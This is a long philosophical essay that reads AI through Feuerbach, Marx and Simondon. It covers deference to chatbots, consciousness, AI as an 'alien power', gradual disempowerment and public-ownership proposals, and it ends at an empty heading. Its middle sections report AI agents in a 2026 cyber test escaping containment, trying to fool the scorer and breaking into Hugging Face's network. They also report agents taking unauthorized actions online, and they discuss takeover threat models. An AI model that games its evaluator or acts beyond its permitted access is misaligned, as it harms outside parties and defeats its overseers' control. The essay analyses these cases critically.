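In *ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment* (2023), Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl tested whether people would follow a chatbot on a moral question. ChatGPT had argued both for and against sacrificing one person to save five. The researchers showed each of 767 Americans one of its answers and asked them to judge such a case. The advice swayed them even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80% said they would have made the same judgment without it.

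This partly reverses Feuerbach's account, in which believers mistake their own conscience for God's command. Many of these people apparently took a chatbot's opinion for their own. They can't have been obeying something they revered, because they didn't notice the chatbot's influence.

In a later experiment, reported in *The Influence of Mental State Attributions on Trust in Large Language Models* (2025), Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Fleming had 410 people rate a language model's mental capacities and then complete a decision task in which they could change their answers after seeing its advice. People who thought the model intelligent were more likely to take the advice, while those who credited it with experiences such as emotion were, if anything, less likely to.

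Feuerbach made a similar distinction about God. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguished God as an object of thought, a timeless being hardly different from reason itself, from the God who pities people and hears their prayers, and he held that only the second matters to religion. Deference to AI looks more like respect for reason, and it can be sensible, since someone who usually gets better answers from a model has grounds for following it. In his January message, the pope objected to "naive and unquestioning reliance" on AI as an oracle, and following advice in an experiment doesn't amount to that.

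A few people have gone as far as worshipping AI, though most people who ask ChatGPT to improve an email do not. In the 2010s, the former Google engineer Anthony Levandowski founded a church called Way of the Future, devoted to a godhead based on AI. He closed it after a few years and announced its revival in 2023.

### Feuerbach's argument without his atheism

The Vatican's 2025 note calls it idolatry to look to AI for the meaning that people once sought in God. It says AI may be more seductive than older idols, which had mouths but could not speak. The note argues that people who treat AI as a greater "Other" are really worshipping humanity, which thereby becomes "enslaved to its own work".

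The Vatican's argument has the same structure as Feuerbach's but doesn't depend on him. The Vatican quotes the biblical Book of Wisdom, which ridicules the idol-maker because he is alive and the thing he worships is not. Feuerbach turned this ancient criticism of other people's gods against the God of the Bible.

The two sides therefore agree about the idol but disagree about what people should do when they give it up. Feuerbach wants them to recognize divine qualities as their own. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV quotes a warning against the modern belief that man is "the sole author of himself", and writes that people find what is more than human through God's grace, not through technology. On his view, humans are the image of God, and AI is a faint image of humans. Feuerbach would agree about AI, but he would say that God is an image of humans.

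The Vatican can consistently criticize the worship of AI and still worship God, because people demonstrably made AI, while Feuerbach's psychology doesn't show that they made God. The claim that anyone who worships AI worships humanity is weaker. Feuerbach's believers imagine human wisdom without its limits, but engineers have actually removed some of those limits. The encyclical acknowledges that AI often surpasses human intelligence in speed and computational capacity, so someone in awe of AI may be admiring an ability that no human has.

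Later papal statements give more attention to control. The 2025 note took seriously the risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival, but called misuse by malicious people more pressing. Gulf Coast Catholic's *Pope Leo XIV Warns Against Entrusting Human-life Decisions to Machines* reports that on August 28, 2026, Leo asked whether people would be able to control these machines or might become the "victim" of their own inventions. Fortune's *Pope Leo warns humanity risks losing itself in a 'paradise of machines'* (2026) reports that in Paris four weeks later, he warned against losing our humanity amid a "paradise of machines". The dangers he described could arise even if no one worshipped AI or was wrong about what it is.

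### A proof that doesn't depend on belief

Unlike Feuerbach's God, who acts only through people who believe in him, AI systems can do things whether or not anyone believes in them. A mathematical proof from November 2026 is a good example.

It concerns square tables of numbers, which mathematicians call matrices. To find a matrix's permanent, one picks a number from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiplies them, and adds up the products for every possible way of picking. A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 billion billion such products. The determinant uses the same products but subtracts half of them, and a shortcut can compute it in only a few thousand steps. In 1979, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

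On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that he was right: the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the releases that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks each step against the rules of logic, regardless of who wrote the proof.

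Crediting the result to AI alone would leave out Valiant, the mathematicians who spent decades on the problem, and the many people who wrote Lean's library of mathematics. To that extent, Feuerbach's complaint applies. But human mathematicians always build on other people's work too, and nobody thinks this makes their proofs mere reflections of their teachers.

The proof is harder to fit into Vallor's account. Physics World's *Lost in the mirror* reports her view that AI systems can't truly innovate or solve new challenges. She could reply that the proof recombines human methods, but nobody had combined them in a way that settled the question. A telescope's mirror also shows astronomers things they have never seen, but it isn't reflecting the astronomers. If a system that answers questions its makers couldn't still counts as a "mirror", we can't infer much about its limits from calling it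 one.

Some of AI's authority, like the majesty of Feuerbach's king, depends on people believing in it. A user who learns that a chatbot wrote equally confident arguments for both sides of a moral question may stop asking it for moral guidance. But that discovery wouldn't change the chatbot's ability to prove theorems, or an agent's ability to change files or send money from an account it can use.

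| What people may credit AI with | What supports it | If everyone stopped believing it |
|---|---|---|
| Affection for the user | Warm language, which a model can learn from human writing | The comfort that depends on the belief would go |
| The wisdom of an oracle | Many good answers, along with confident mistakes | People would check its advice more often |
| Ability to prove theorems | Proofs that software has checked | The proofs would still be correct |
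| Consciousness | Disputed, because there is no agreed test | The answer would be the same as before |

### Why consciousness remains disputed

An AI system's statements about its experiences are poor evidence of whether it has any. It learned from many human descriptions of pain and joy, so it could describe either without feeling it. Developers also train models in how to talk about themselves, so a model's denial that it has experiences is no more reliable than a claim that it does. Feuerbach's explanation works well here, because people would probably sense a mind behind such fluent language whether or not there was one. But as with belief in God, explaining why people hold the belief doesn't show that it is false.

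Looking inside the system doesn't settle the matter either, because scientists disagree about what to look for. Some theories explain consciousness by how a system processes information, for example by making it available to many parts of the system at once. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues (2023) assumed that the right computations would be enough for consciousness and listed indicators drawn from such theories. They judged that no AI system at the time was a strong candidate, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that had the indicators.

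Vallor rejects that assumption. She argues that minds depend on brains and that the rest of the body also drives mental life. Leo XIV writes just as firmly in the encyclical that AI systems have no experiences and don't understand what they produce. One paragraph earlier, though, he acknowledges that these systems' internal representations and computational processes remain unknown. His confidence must therefore come from his view that understanding requires a body, relationships and a spiritual life, and anyone who doubts that view has less reason to share it.

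He also has a practical argument that doesn't depend on the answer. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* reports that on October 30, 2026, he opposed granting AI systems rights or legal personhood, because doing so could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm to confront "a faceless entity". That is a good reason not to let a company blame its model, but it wouldn't justify ignoring a system's suffering if there were strong evidence of it.

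### Simondon on misunderstood machines

The French philosopher Gilbert Simondon (1924–1989) thought people's main mistake about machines was failing to see what is human in them. In *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* (1958), he argues that machines contain human thought and gestures in a fixed, working form. He says that people who don't understand how machines work treat them as foreigners. They see machines as mere useful matter or as robots with hostile intentions, and often as both.

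Liljenberg (2026), in *Have We Enslaved the Machines?*, finds this confusion in "clanker", a term of abuse for robots and AI that spread online in 2025. People use it to mark machines as inferior, but an insult only makes sense if there is someone to insult. Liljenberg also gives a Marxist reading, in which the insult's real target is the technology companies that profit from automation. For example, a man who shouts "clanker" at a chatbot may well be angry with the company that replaced him.

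Simondon thought that Marx had explained only part of alienation. He argued that a factory owner who knows a machine only as an investment is alienated from it, and so is a worker who only follows its rhythm, even if the workers own the factory. He proposed technical education as the remedy, so that people could work among machines as a conductor works among musicians.

This describes the translator's situation better than simply saying that she projects her own powers onto AI. If she learned how language models work, she might stop assuming that a fluent sentence is accurate, and she might recognize other translators' work in it. Using AI evidently doesn't teach people this by itself, since the frequent users in Colombatto and Fleming's survey were the most inclined to attribute experience to ChatGPT. A mill worker could take a loom apart and see how every piece moved the next, but the engineers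 who train a language model can examine all its numbers and still be unable to explain many of its answers. Even they have only part of the understanding that Simondon recommended.

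## Whether an AI system can itself be the alien power

Marx held that only a human can be the alien power. He could easily rule out the gods, because God as Feuerbach described him could not act without believers. AI is harder to rule out, because an AI agent with access to a bank account can send money whether or not anyone believes in it. If an AI system can rule people in its own right, Marx was wrong; otherwise, people who fear AI should fear its owners instead.

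### Marx's elimination with AI added

Marx considered gods, nature and other humans as candidates for the alien power, and he assumed that a master owns the product, commands the work and benefits from the result. His reasons for ruling out gods and nature don't rule out AI. AI systems exist, and unlike nature, they can give instructions. Delivery companies, for example, already use software to direct drivers to their next stop. The answer therefore depends on whether an AI system can fill each of the master's three roles.

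An AI system legally owns nothing because it isn't a legal person. But companies aren't human either, and lawmakers let them own mills. They could let AI systems own property too. A system might also control property without legal title. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) suggests that some AI systems may come to "effectively own themselves". For example, an agent could earn fees online and spend them on renting the computers it runs on, through a company whose only human director has stopped checking the accounts.

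It is easier for an AI system to command labor. The principal clerk whom Adam Smith described ran the works without owning them, and an AI agent can do much of a clerk's job. But the clerk's authority came from the owner, who could dismiss him. An agent commands in its own right only if the people entitled to switch it off can't do so.

It is least clear whether an AI system can benefit from anything. In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2026) argues that AI agents currently act for purposes that come from outside them, while living things have their own. On this view, a hen scratches for food because hens need to eat, but an agent buys advertising because a company gave it the task. Shea allows that nonliving things could have purposes of their own, and he sees "tiny hints" that AI systems could develop them. But an agent with its own purposes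 might still gain nothing from achieving them if it has no experiences, and scientists disagree about how to tell whether it has any.

An AI system that only held the title to a factory would be like a six-year-old who inherited an estate, since someone else would have to give the orders. One that only benefited from the factory wouldn't be a master either. Command matters more to the person under it than ownership or benefit does. Marx expected one person's torment to be another's pleasure, but a driver isn't any freer because the system that directs her takes no pleasure in it. If an AI system could command people without their being able to stop it, it would make sense to call it an alien power even if it didn't benefit.

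### A company run by AI agents

Suppose the board of a parcel company lets AI agents set prices, hire drivers and decide where to invest. The shareholders collect the profit. When a rival cuts its prices, the agents match them within minutes and lower the drivers' pay from $2.00 to $1.80 a parcel. A driver who delivers 100 parcels a day now earns $20 less a day. She calls the office, and the manager tells her that nobody there decided to cut her pay.

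The parcel company owns the vans, its shareholders benefit, and its AI agents tell the driver what to do. Different people can also hold Marx's three roles in a mill with many shareholders, but there a human manager still commands the weavers. The parcel company's board could say that it commands the driver through its agents, as a mill owner commands weavers through an overseer. Whether that is true depends on what would happen if the board disagreed with the agents.

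| How the company sets the driver's pay | Who commands her |
|---|---|
| The agents propose a rate, and a manager considers it and can refuse | The manager |
| The agents set the rate, and the board can change it at little cost | The board, through the agents |
| The agents set the rate, and the company would lose its customers if people did the job more slowly | The board in law, though competition leaves it little choice |
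| The agents set the rate and keep the board from changing it | The agents |

A manager who approves 500 rates an hour without reading them isn't really in charge, regardless of the company's rules. But the board could tell the agents never to pay less than $2.00. If the company could afford this and the board didn't bother, the manager misled the driver, because somebody did decide her pay by giving the agents an aim that left out the drivers.

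The agents may also be stricter than a human master with the same aim. A mill owner might accept a smaller profit out of pity for his weavers, but agents instructed to maximize profit will look for every saving their instructions allow. The board's instructions therefore matter more than a mill owner's would, because the driver has no human overseer who might quietly ignore the worst of them.

### The case that the power is always human

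In *Have we lost control over AI?* (2026), Alberto Garzón, a Spanish economist and former government minister, blames the owners of AI rather than the technology. He calls AI "a product with owners" and thinks the story of Frankenstein's monster suits them because it draws attention away from the monster's maker. In his view, humanity can't be about to lose control of AI, because a few billionaires have always had that control and most people never did.

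Garzón, drawing on the Marxist writer Richard Seymour, argues that AI can act only with infrastructure, permissions and objectives that humans have supplied. In *The extinction pitch*, Seymour (2026) argues that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. People may say that a thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees because this predicts what it will do, a way of talking that philosophers call the intentional stance. Seymour thinks those who warn of an AI takeover start by talking this way, then slip into treating the goal as a real cause that could give rise to further goals, such as gaining money or avoiding shutdown. If an AI system has any goals, he says, they are human purposes that its design reflects.

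This argument fits Marx's description of a poor family's cellar, which he called an "alien power" even though only the landlord could throw the family out. It also explains why owners might like to talk about dangerous machines, since a company that warns its product might end the world is also telling investors how powerful the product is. Seymour calls this "criti-hype", the scholar Lee Vinsel's word for criticism of a technology that also advertises it.

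But the thermostat is an awkward example for Seymour, because its setting causes the heating to come on even though nobody thinks it has a mind. An AI system's goals could likewise be real causes without being conscious wishes. Garzón is wrong that programmers write all of a model's objectives in advance. They choose the training data and rewards, but they can't be sure what the model will learn to aim at.

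### What happened at Hugging Face

Both writers had in mind an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could break into computer systems. The models escaped the test environment and broke into the network of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged that its models had done this and that it had relaxed their usual refusals for the test.

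Seymour says, "Nothing went rogue." OpenAI had connected its models to software for cyberattacks, and they carried one out. He says they broke into a Hugging Face server because they had inferred that it held the solutions to their tasks, and he blames OpenAI for testing them carelessly in its race with Anthropic.

The agents' motives seem to have been stranger than that. According to the newsletter Platformer, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra found that they had already worked out how to get the answer to any question in the test. The automated scorer never checked whether they had reached the answers in the intended way, but they acted as if it would, and tried to tamper with it or fool it. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer.

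Nobody had asked the agents to fool a scorer. They also did something Seymour thinks talk of goals can't explain. Their aim of getting a good score led them to aim to deceive the scorer, which led them to aim to get into another company's network. His general warning still has some merit, because the agents could have done all this without having feelings or wanting power for its own sake.

The newsletter Hyperdimensional points out that no human knew of the break-in or approved it, and that the agents never copied themselves to other computers. The models stayed on OpenAI's machines, so the company could have shut the agents down, but it didn't know it needed to. This supports Garzón's view that the owners had the means of control. It also shows that those means are of little use when the owner isn't monitoring the agents.

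### Whether responsibility settles who has the power

Garzón's best reply is that whoever deployed a system without safeguards is still politically responsible if behavior nobody foresaw does harm. This seems right. OpenAI chose the test, relaxed the refusals and failed to contain the agents, so it would be absurd to let the company blame its software.

But someone can be responsible for something without controlling it. Azeem Azhar (2026), in *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok*, recalls the worm that Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released in November 1988. The small program copied itself from one computer to the next more effectively than he had intended, and within a day it had infected about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet at the time. It would have made no sense to put the worm on trial, and a court later convicted Morris, even though he could not stop the worm on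 the night it spread.

Garzón compares AI to a nuclear bomb, an instrument that kills only because somebody has decided to use it. The comparison fits a general who orders an AI-guided strike better than it fits the July incident, because OpenAI didn't choose Hugging Face as a target.

American lawmakers have proposed duties for AI companies, though not necessarily because of the July incident. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes the newest version of a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would make AI developers report critical incidents and undergo audits. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to turn off their systems quickly, even after losing control of them. Both bills hold the owners responsible, as Garzón does, but the second would serve little purpose if owners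 could always stop their systems.

Marx asked who the worker's master was, which is a question about power. A driver can know that the parcel company must compensate her for illegal pay cuts without knowing whether anyone at the company could have prevented them.

### The case that AI can hold power itself

Some writers on the left reject the idea that fear of AI is mostly advertising. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in the American left-wing magazine *The Nation* in September 2026, Futrelle advises readers to "Be afraid, and regulate aggressively." Nicolas Villarreal makes a more theoretical case in *Marxism in the Age of AI* (2026). He complains that socialist writers have mostly treated artificial general intelligence, meaning machines as capable as humans across all tasks, as a salesman's fantasy. He calls this denialism and traces it to what the scholar Leif Weatherby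 calls "remainder humanism", the habit of defining the human as whatever machines can't yet do, which is a shrinking remainder.

Villarreal's evidence is that AI agents have broken into real computer systems and that AI has solved famous problems in mathematics. He grants that they often combined known techniques, but points out that machines couldn't do these things a year earlier. He argues that using language is a form of thinking, so language models are on a direct path to general intelligence, which he expects by 2040. In 2023 he called such systems "artificial universal machines", because they could do any kind of labor. He expects them to bring a new phase of class struggle and a new economic logic.

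If Villarreal is right, AI could do the work of managers and investors as well as that of weavers and drivers, so owners would have less need for people to give orders. But a general intelligence might still serve its shareholders, just as a brilliant manager can spend forty years making money for someone else. Villarreal's argument shows that AI could give the orders, but it doesn't settle whether AI would also escape its owners' control.

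In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales asks whether humans would lose power if AI systems gained a great deal of it. The answer isn't obvious, because "power" can mean power *over* people, which is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't, or power *to* do things, which is a capacity for a wide range of actions. One party can gain the second kind without another losing it. For example, when a scientist cures cancer, she can do more with her new wealth and her patients can do more with their new health.

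The usual argument that AI will seek power concerns the second kind. Money and computers help with almost any goal, so a system that pursues a goal has a reason to acquire them. Bales objects that this doesn't yet show that anyone will be under the system's control. He distinguishes three losses people might suffer, which the table compares with Marx's account.

| Loss | What it means | The closest case in Marx |
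|---|---|---|
| Domination | AI has illegitimate power over people | An employer's command over a weaver |
| Incapacitation | People can no longer get food and shelter or build a decent life | A bricklayer without land or bricks |
| Disenfranchisement | Humans no longer influence the course of civilization | An "inhuman power" that rules everyone, including the capitalist |

For all three, it is enough that an AI system selects its actions to promote some goal and has the means to do so. The system need not be conscious or legally own anything.

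Bales says an AI system might seek power over people to use their labor, or to stop them from switching it off or building a rival. It could force them to work, or it could become rich and hire them. Bales thinks such employment needn't make people's daily lives worse and might improve them. On one view he discusses, employment that benefited them wouldn't be domination. Marx would have disagreed, since he thought better pay left workers no freer, and an AI system that doubled the driver's pay would still be in the capitalist's position.

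Such a system would have to be strong enough to control people but weak enough to need or fear them. Bales calls this range the Goldilocks zone. A system far more capable than humans could do the work better itself and would have little reason to command anyone. It could still make people poor and powerless by taking land, energy and materials, but not through their own labor for a master. Marx's account therefore fits rule by a moderately powerful AI better than by an overwhelmingly powerful one.

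The worst outcomes also depend on what AI systems aim at. A system whose goal is to advise on one stock trade in the next minute would gain nothing from controlling a continent. One that aims to make as much money as possible, forever, might seek power without limit. Bales considers the evidence for such unlimited goals speculative, and doubts that using force would always help an AI system, since people might fight back with AI systems of their own. He guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably. Paul Christiano, one of several AI researchers who warned of the danger in September 2026, is more worried. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

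### Whether unintended action amounts to rule

Azhar notes that OpenAI alone identified six more incidents like the one in July. Bruce Schneier, in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, describes an investigation by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The institute had given several models the same cybersecurity challenge a total of 122 times. In 10 of those runs (about 8%), an agent took unauthorized action on the live internet aimed at real people or organizations. One model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, took 17 of the 19 such actions.

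Still, an agent that escapes its owner's control doesn't thereby control anyone else. Marx's alien power lasts, and people have to arrange their lives around it. A thief who takes the potter's bowl doesn't get to decide what she makes next. After the break-in at Hugging Face, its employees didn't start working for the agents or come to depend on them for their wages.

The parcel company's agents come much closer to this, even if they do exactly what the board wants, because they decide every day whether the driver works and what she earns. If ruling means directing someone's life over time, an obedient AI system can take part in it far more than a disobedient one, though on its owner's behalf. Evidence from 2026 shows agents acting against their makers' intentions for short periods and with narrow aims, such as fooling a scorer. To rule in its own right, an AI system would have to combine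 that independence with lasting control over what people need.

Observers disagree about how close the July agents came. The writer Venkatesh Rao describes two extreme accounts of the incident. In one, hundreds of agents discovered each other, built institutions and passed a primitive culture to their successors. In the other, OpenAI ran badly contained software with too many privileges. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, leans toward the second and calls the explanation of such "swarms" relatively mundane. He may be right about how they work, but a mundane program can still do a lot of damage, as the Morris worm did. Even if the agents did form something like institutions, they had no human subjects.

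### Power that no one holds

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control of their societies without any AI system disobeying its owner. They call this gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies and states have served people fairly well partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but mostly because neither could run without people. A shop sells coffee because customers have money, and customers have money mainly because employers need their work. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labor for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

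If AI does the work instead, this arrangement breaks down. Strikes lose their force when a company can replace the strikers with software. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to please its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages. Companies can use their growing wealth to influence the government, which makes it harder for voters to protect their position by law. Young people may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which gives employers even more reason to use AI.

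People could lose influence without becoming poorer. Suppose, using invented numbers and ignoring price changes for now, that an economy produces 100 and pays 60 in wages. AI then raises output to 400 while wages stay at 60. Workers can buy as much as before, but their share of output has fallen from 60% to 15%, so producers have less reason to care what they want. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If AI companies then bid up the price of land and energy until 60 no longer pays for a home and heating, people face absolute disempowerment.

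The weavers' wages in the loom example also rose while their share fell. But the mill owner still needed their work, so Marx could expect workers to end his power by refusing to do the work that renewed it. People whom nobody needs to hire can't do this. In Marx's account, people are subject to a power because they keep working for it, whereas in gradual disempowerment they lose their influence because their work is no longer needed.

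It is doubtful whether this still counts as alienated labor. A driver who has lost her job to a machine isn't alienated from her work, since she has none. She may be alienated from what people's past work produced, if AI systems trained on the records of that work now run an economy she can't influence. She is in a similar position to the unemployed bricklayer, who knew how to build but owned no land or bricks, except that she may never find another employer.

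Gradual disempowerment has more in common with Marx's passages about the "inhuman power" of capital over the capitalist. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that insist on close human oversight will lose to companies that don't. A parcel company's board may have to stop making decisions because its rivals' boards have, just as the calico manufacturer had to cut his prices because his rivals did. This fits the idea that capital rules through its owners, except that the owners have less and less to do.

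An alien power doesn't need a mind. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* rejects the view that large models are intelligent agents and compares them to markets and state bureaucracies, which also let people use information that others have gathered. Seymour would welcome the rejection of that view. But the price of calico ruined mill owners even though a price isn't an agent, so AI might also have power over people without being an agent, as a market does.

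AI companies' conduct is some evidence of the pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Seymour reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years at more than 10%, yet Hubinger still works there. According to Seymour, people in the industry justify building such systems by saying that less careful people would otherwise build them first. Garzón finds it odd that those who issue the warnings have the greatest financial interest in carrying on, but it is less odd if they believe that stopping alone would achieve nothing. Mill owners made the same excuse for low wages, and it was only sometimes true.

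The weakest part of the theory concerns the shareholders. If they keep collecting the profits, they keep deciding what to buy, and the economy still serves human wishes, though only those of a few people. That would be rule by a minority, as Garzón says. The theory of Kulveit and colleagues requires the owners to hand over their spending and investment to AI as well, until most economic activity has nothing to do with what any human wants. Some owners may do so because it makes them richer. But they would have a strong reason to keep the right to withdraw their money, and nothing that happened in 2026 suggests that they were losing it.

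For now, the owners' power is the best documented. They decide what to build and where to use it, and in July the agents were still running on OpenAI's machines. The owners' power is limited, because they can fail to notice what their systems do and may fear that rivals will overtake them if they slow down. The parcel driver is under the board's power as long as the board can change her rate, even if it never looks at the rate. She also has a little power while the company needs someone to carry parcels up the stairs. If she and the other drivers refuse to work on the Monday before Christmas, the agents will have to offer them more or leave the parcels in the depot. Once the company has machines that can climb stairs, the parcels will arrive even if the drivers refuse to work.

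## What would end the alienation: recognition, ownership or control

A parcel driver whose refusal to work no longer stops the deliveries needs some other way to influence the company. Her demands should depend on what has gone wrong. Feuerbach would tell people to recognize AI's powers as their own, while Marx would tell them to abolish private property in the machines. Others think it is most urgent to ensure that somebody can overrule the AI agents.

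### What recognition can change

Feuerbach thought believers would recover their powers once they understood that they had made God out of those powers. In *Private Property and Communism*, part of the third manuscript, Marx explains why such understanding can end only religious estrangement. Religious estrangement occurs "only in the realm of consciousness", he writes, but economic estrangement "is that of real life". He acknowledges that communism began with atheism in the case of Robert Owen, the British mill owner and socialist, but he calls the atheist's love of humanity abstract because it doesn't lead directly to action.

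Recognition would still help with AI, because it gives people a reason to ask for a share. People who think a few geniuses invented AI are unlikely to feel that anyone owes them anything. But the driver could learn exactly how a language model works and still earn $1.80 a parcel.

### Why higher or equal wages are not enough

Workers exchange their working hours, and whatever they make in them, for a wage. "Estranged Labour" therefore treats wages and private property as parts of one arrangement, and Marx expects the end of one to bring the end of the other. A weaver who gets a raise still has to sell her hours, so he calls a forced increase "better payment for the slave" and says it wouldn't give workers their "human status and dignity".

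Marx's comparison of a wage increase to better pay for a slave is unfair in one respect, because a weaver with a year's savings can turn down a bad job, while a slave can't save up and leave. His point still holds for the hours she still works for wages.

Proudhon's plan for equal wages has a similar problem. Marx says it would give everyone the relation to labor that workers have now and make society "an abstract capitalist". Suppose a town takes over the mill and pays everyone there the same. The weaver no longer makes an owner rich, but she still sells her hours, and an official now decides what she weaves.

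### Crude communism and the sense of having

Marx makes the same charge against what he calls crude communism, whose followers want to end private property by having the community own everything. He thinks they still see the world as property owners do, because possession is the only relation to things they can imagine. They want to destroy anything that not everyone can own, and to disregard talent. Under their system, everybody becomes a worker, and the community pays equal wages as "the universal capitalist".

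Marx blames envy for this. Crude communists, he says, want to bring everyone down to a fixed minimum, even if that means giving up culture and civilization. His harshest example is their proposal to replace marriage with a "community of women", in which men would hold women in common instead of one each. Marx takes this as proof that crude communists still regard people as possessions. He also criticizes a more political communism, whose supporters aim to overcome alienation but still think in terms of property.

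The communism Marx favored would keep "the entire wealth of previous development", including the machines. He calls the history of industry an "open book of man's essential powers", because a mill shows what people can do even while it belongs to someone else. Destroying the mill would make no sense, because he wanted people to recover those powers.

Recovering them meant more than owning things. Private property, Marx writes, has made people so "stupid and one-sided" that they think an object is theirs only when they possess or use it. He calls this the sense of having and thinks it has displaced all the other senses. People can also make the world their own by seeing, hearing, thinking and loving. A dealer in minerals sees a stone's price and misses its beauty. A starving man can't care how well his food is cooked. Marx adds that people develop such abilities only by using them, since only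 music awakens an ear for music. He also thinks people can come to share in each other's enjoyment.

So besides a share of the mill, a weaver would need enough food and free time to develop an ear for music, and work that used more of her abilities than minding a loom does. Marx doesn't explain who would run the mill in the meantime. In "Estranged Labour" he promises to define private property's relation to "truly human and social property", but the manuscript breaks off before he does. He regards communism as the necessary next stage of society, not its final form.

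### State ownership in the twentieth century

The Soviet Union did to a whole country roughly what the town did to the mill. By the 1930s the state owned almost all of industry. Ministries set the targets, and the managers they appointed gave the orders. A decree in force from June 1940 until 1956 made it a crime to quit a job without permission. When workers in Novocherkassk went on strike in 1962 over food prices and pay, soldiers shot at them. Critics conclude that abolishing private ownership left workers with no more control than before, and sometimes with less.

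Marx's defenders reply that he had attacked this arrangement in 1844, with the state as the universal capitalist. In *The Ethical Foundations of Marxism*, the philosopher Eugene Kamenka (1962) finds it unclear what Marx gained in practice by turning questions about property into questions about alienation, but he counts the criticism of crude communism as one concrete result.

The reply works for the notebooks but less well for Marx's later writing. In the *Communist Manifesto* (1848), he and Engels proposed transferring all the instruments of production to the state. They expected the workers to run the state, but didn't explain how an individual worker could overrule a ministry. Yugoslavia tried to solve this problem from 1950 by letting workers elect councils to manage their firms, though managers and party officials often kept most of the influence. Public ownership therefore gives people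 control only if they have a way to exercise it, and current proposals for AI differ widely on this point.

### Payment for training data

In December 2025, a committee set up by India's industry department proposed that AI companies pay for the works they train on. *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025), from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk, describes the terms. Developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawfully obtained, and rights holders could not refuse. Once a developer started selling its product, it would pay a fixed percentage of its worldwide revenue to a nonprofit body, which would distribute the money to creators. Developers would also have to disclose the datasets they used.

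At a rate of 1%, a company that took in $10 billion would pay $100 million, or an average of $100 each if a million creators had a claim. Nobody would have to work out how much of the model came from a particular novel, and creators wouldn't have to prove piracy, unlike the authors who sued Anthropic.

But the novelist would lose the right to keep their work out of training. The Indian digital rights group SFLC.in objects in *Comments on DPIIT Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright* that creators would therefore lose autonomy over their work. Marx's complaint about wages applies here almost unchanged. The plan would compensate people for part of what they lose when a company owns the product, but it wouldn't give them any of the product or a say in its use. An illustrator might earn more from the fund as she lost more customers to the model.

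The European Parliament also wants creators to receive fair payment, but it opposes letting AI companies buy a global license for a flat fee, according to its summary, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*. It took this position in a resolution that passed by 460 votes to 71 on March 10, 2026 (Lacourt, 2026, *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI*). India's plan has stalled. A second paper due in February still hadn't appeared by October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

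### A public stake and a dividend

Senator Bernie Sanders starts from the same fact as the Indian committee but asks for ownership. When he introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on June 18, 2026, he said that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity". His office gives the terms in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The largest American AI companies would pay a one-time tax of half their stock. Fortune (2026) reports that the threshold for the tax would be $200 million in annual sales. A public fund would hold the shares. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote them in the public interest.

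Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. A 5% dividend would come to $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 for every American. For the median data worker in the American survey, that is just over two weeks' income, so she would still need her job. Sanders hopes the payments will eventually guarantee everyone a decent standard of living. If they did, they would remove the need that makes labor "forced" in Marx's sense. Royalties for training data are unlikely to do that. People could then take a job because they cared about the work, like the violin restorer, or turn it down.

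The dividend would go only to Americans, however. The Kenyans who labeled violent text for OpenAI would not receive it, although they are part of humanity and helped make ChatGPT.

Half the stock might also give the commissioners less than half the voting power. At Anthropic, a commission holding ordinary shares could not outvote the co-founders. It could block a decision there only if the law changed the voting rules as well as the ownership.

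The fund would also give the public a reason to want AI companies to grow. Kimball (2026) warns in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that the government would gain major control over these companies and an incentive to never let them fail. If a commission slowed a company down for safety and this halved the dividend, each American would lose about $500 a year. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but his dividend would make slowing it down less popular.

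*OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes talks about a much smaller public share, and *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman) suggests that AI companies may want such deals as insurance against regulation. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) defends government stakes in major companies and says critics overlook their civic benefits. Those benefits would depend heavily on who appointed the people voting the shares.

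### Public models and works councils

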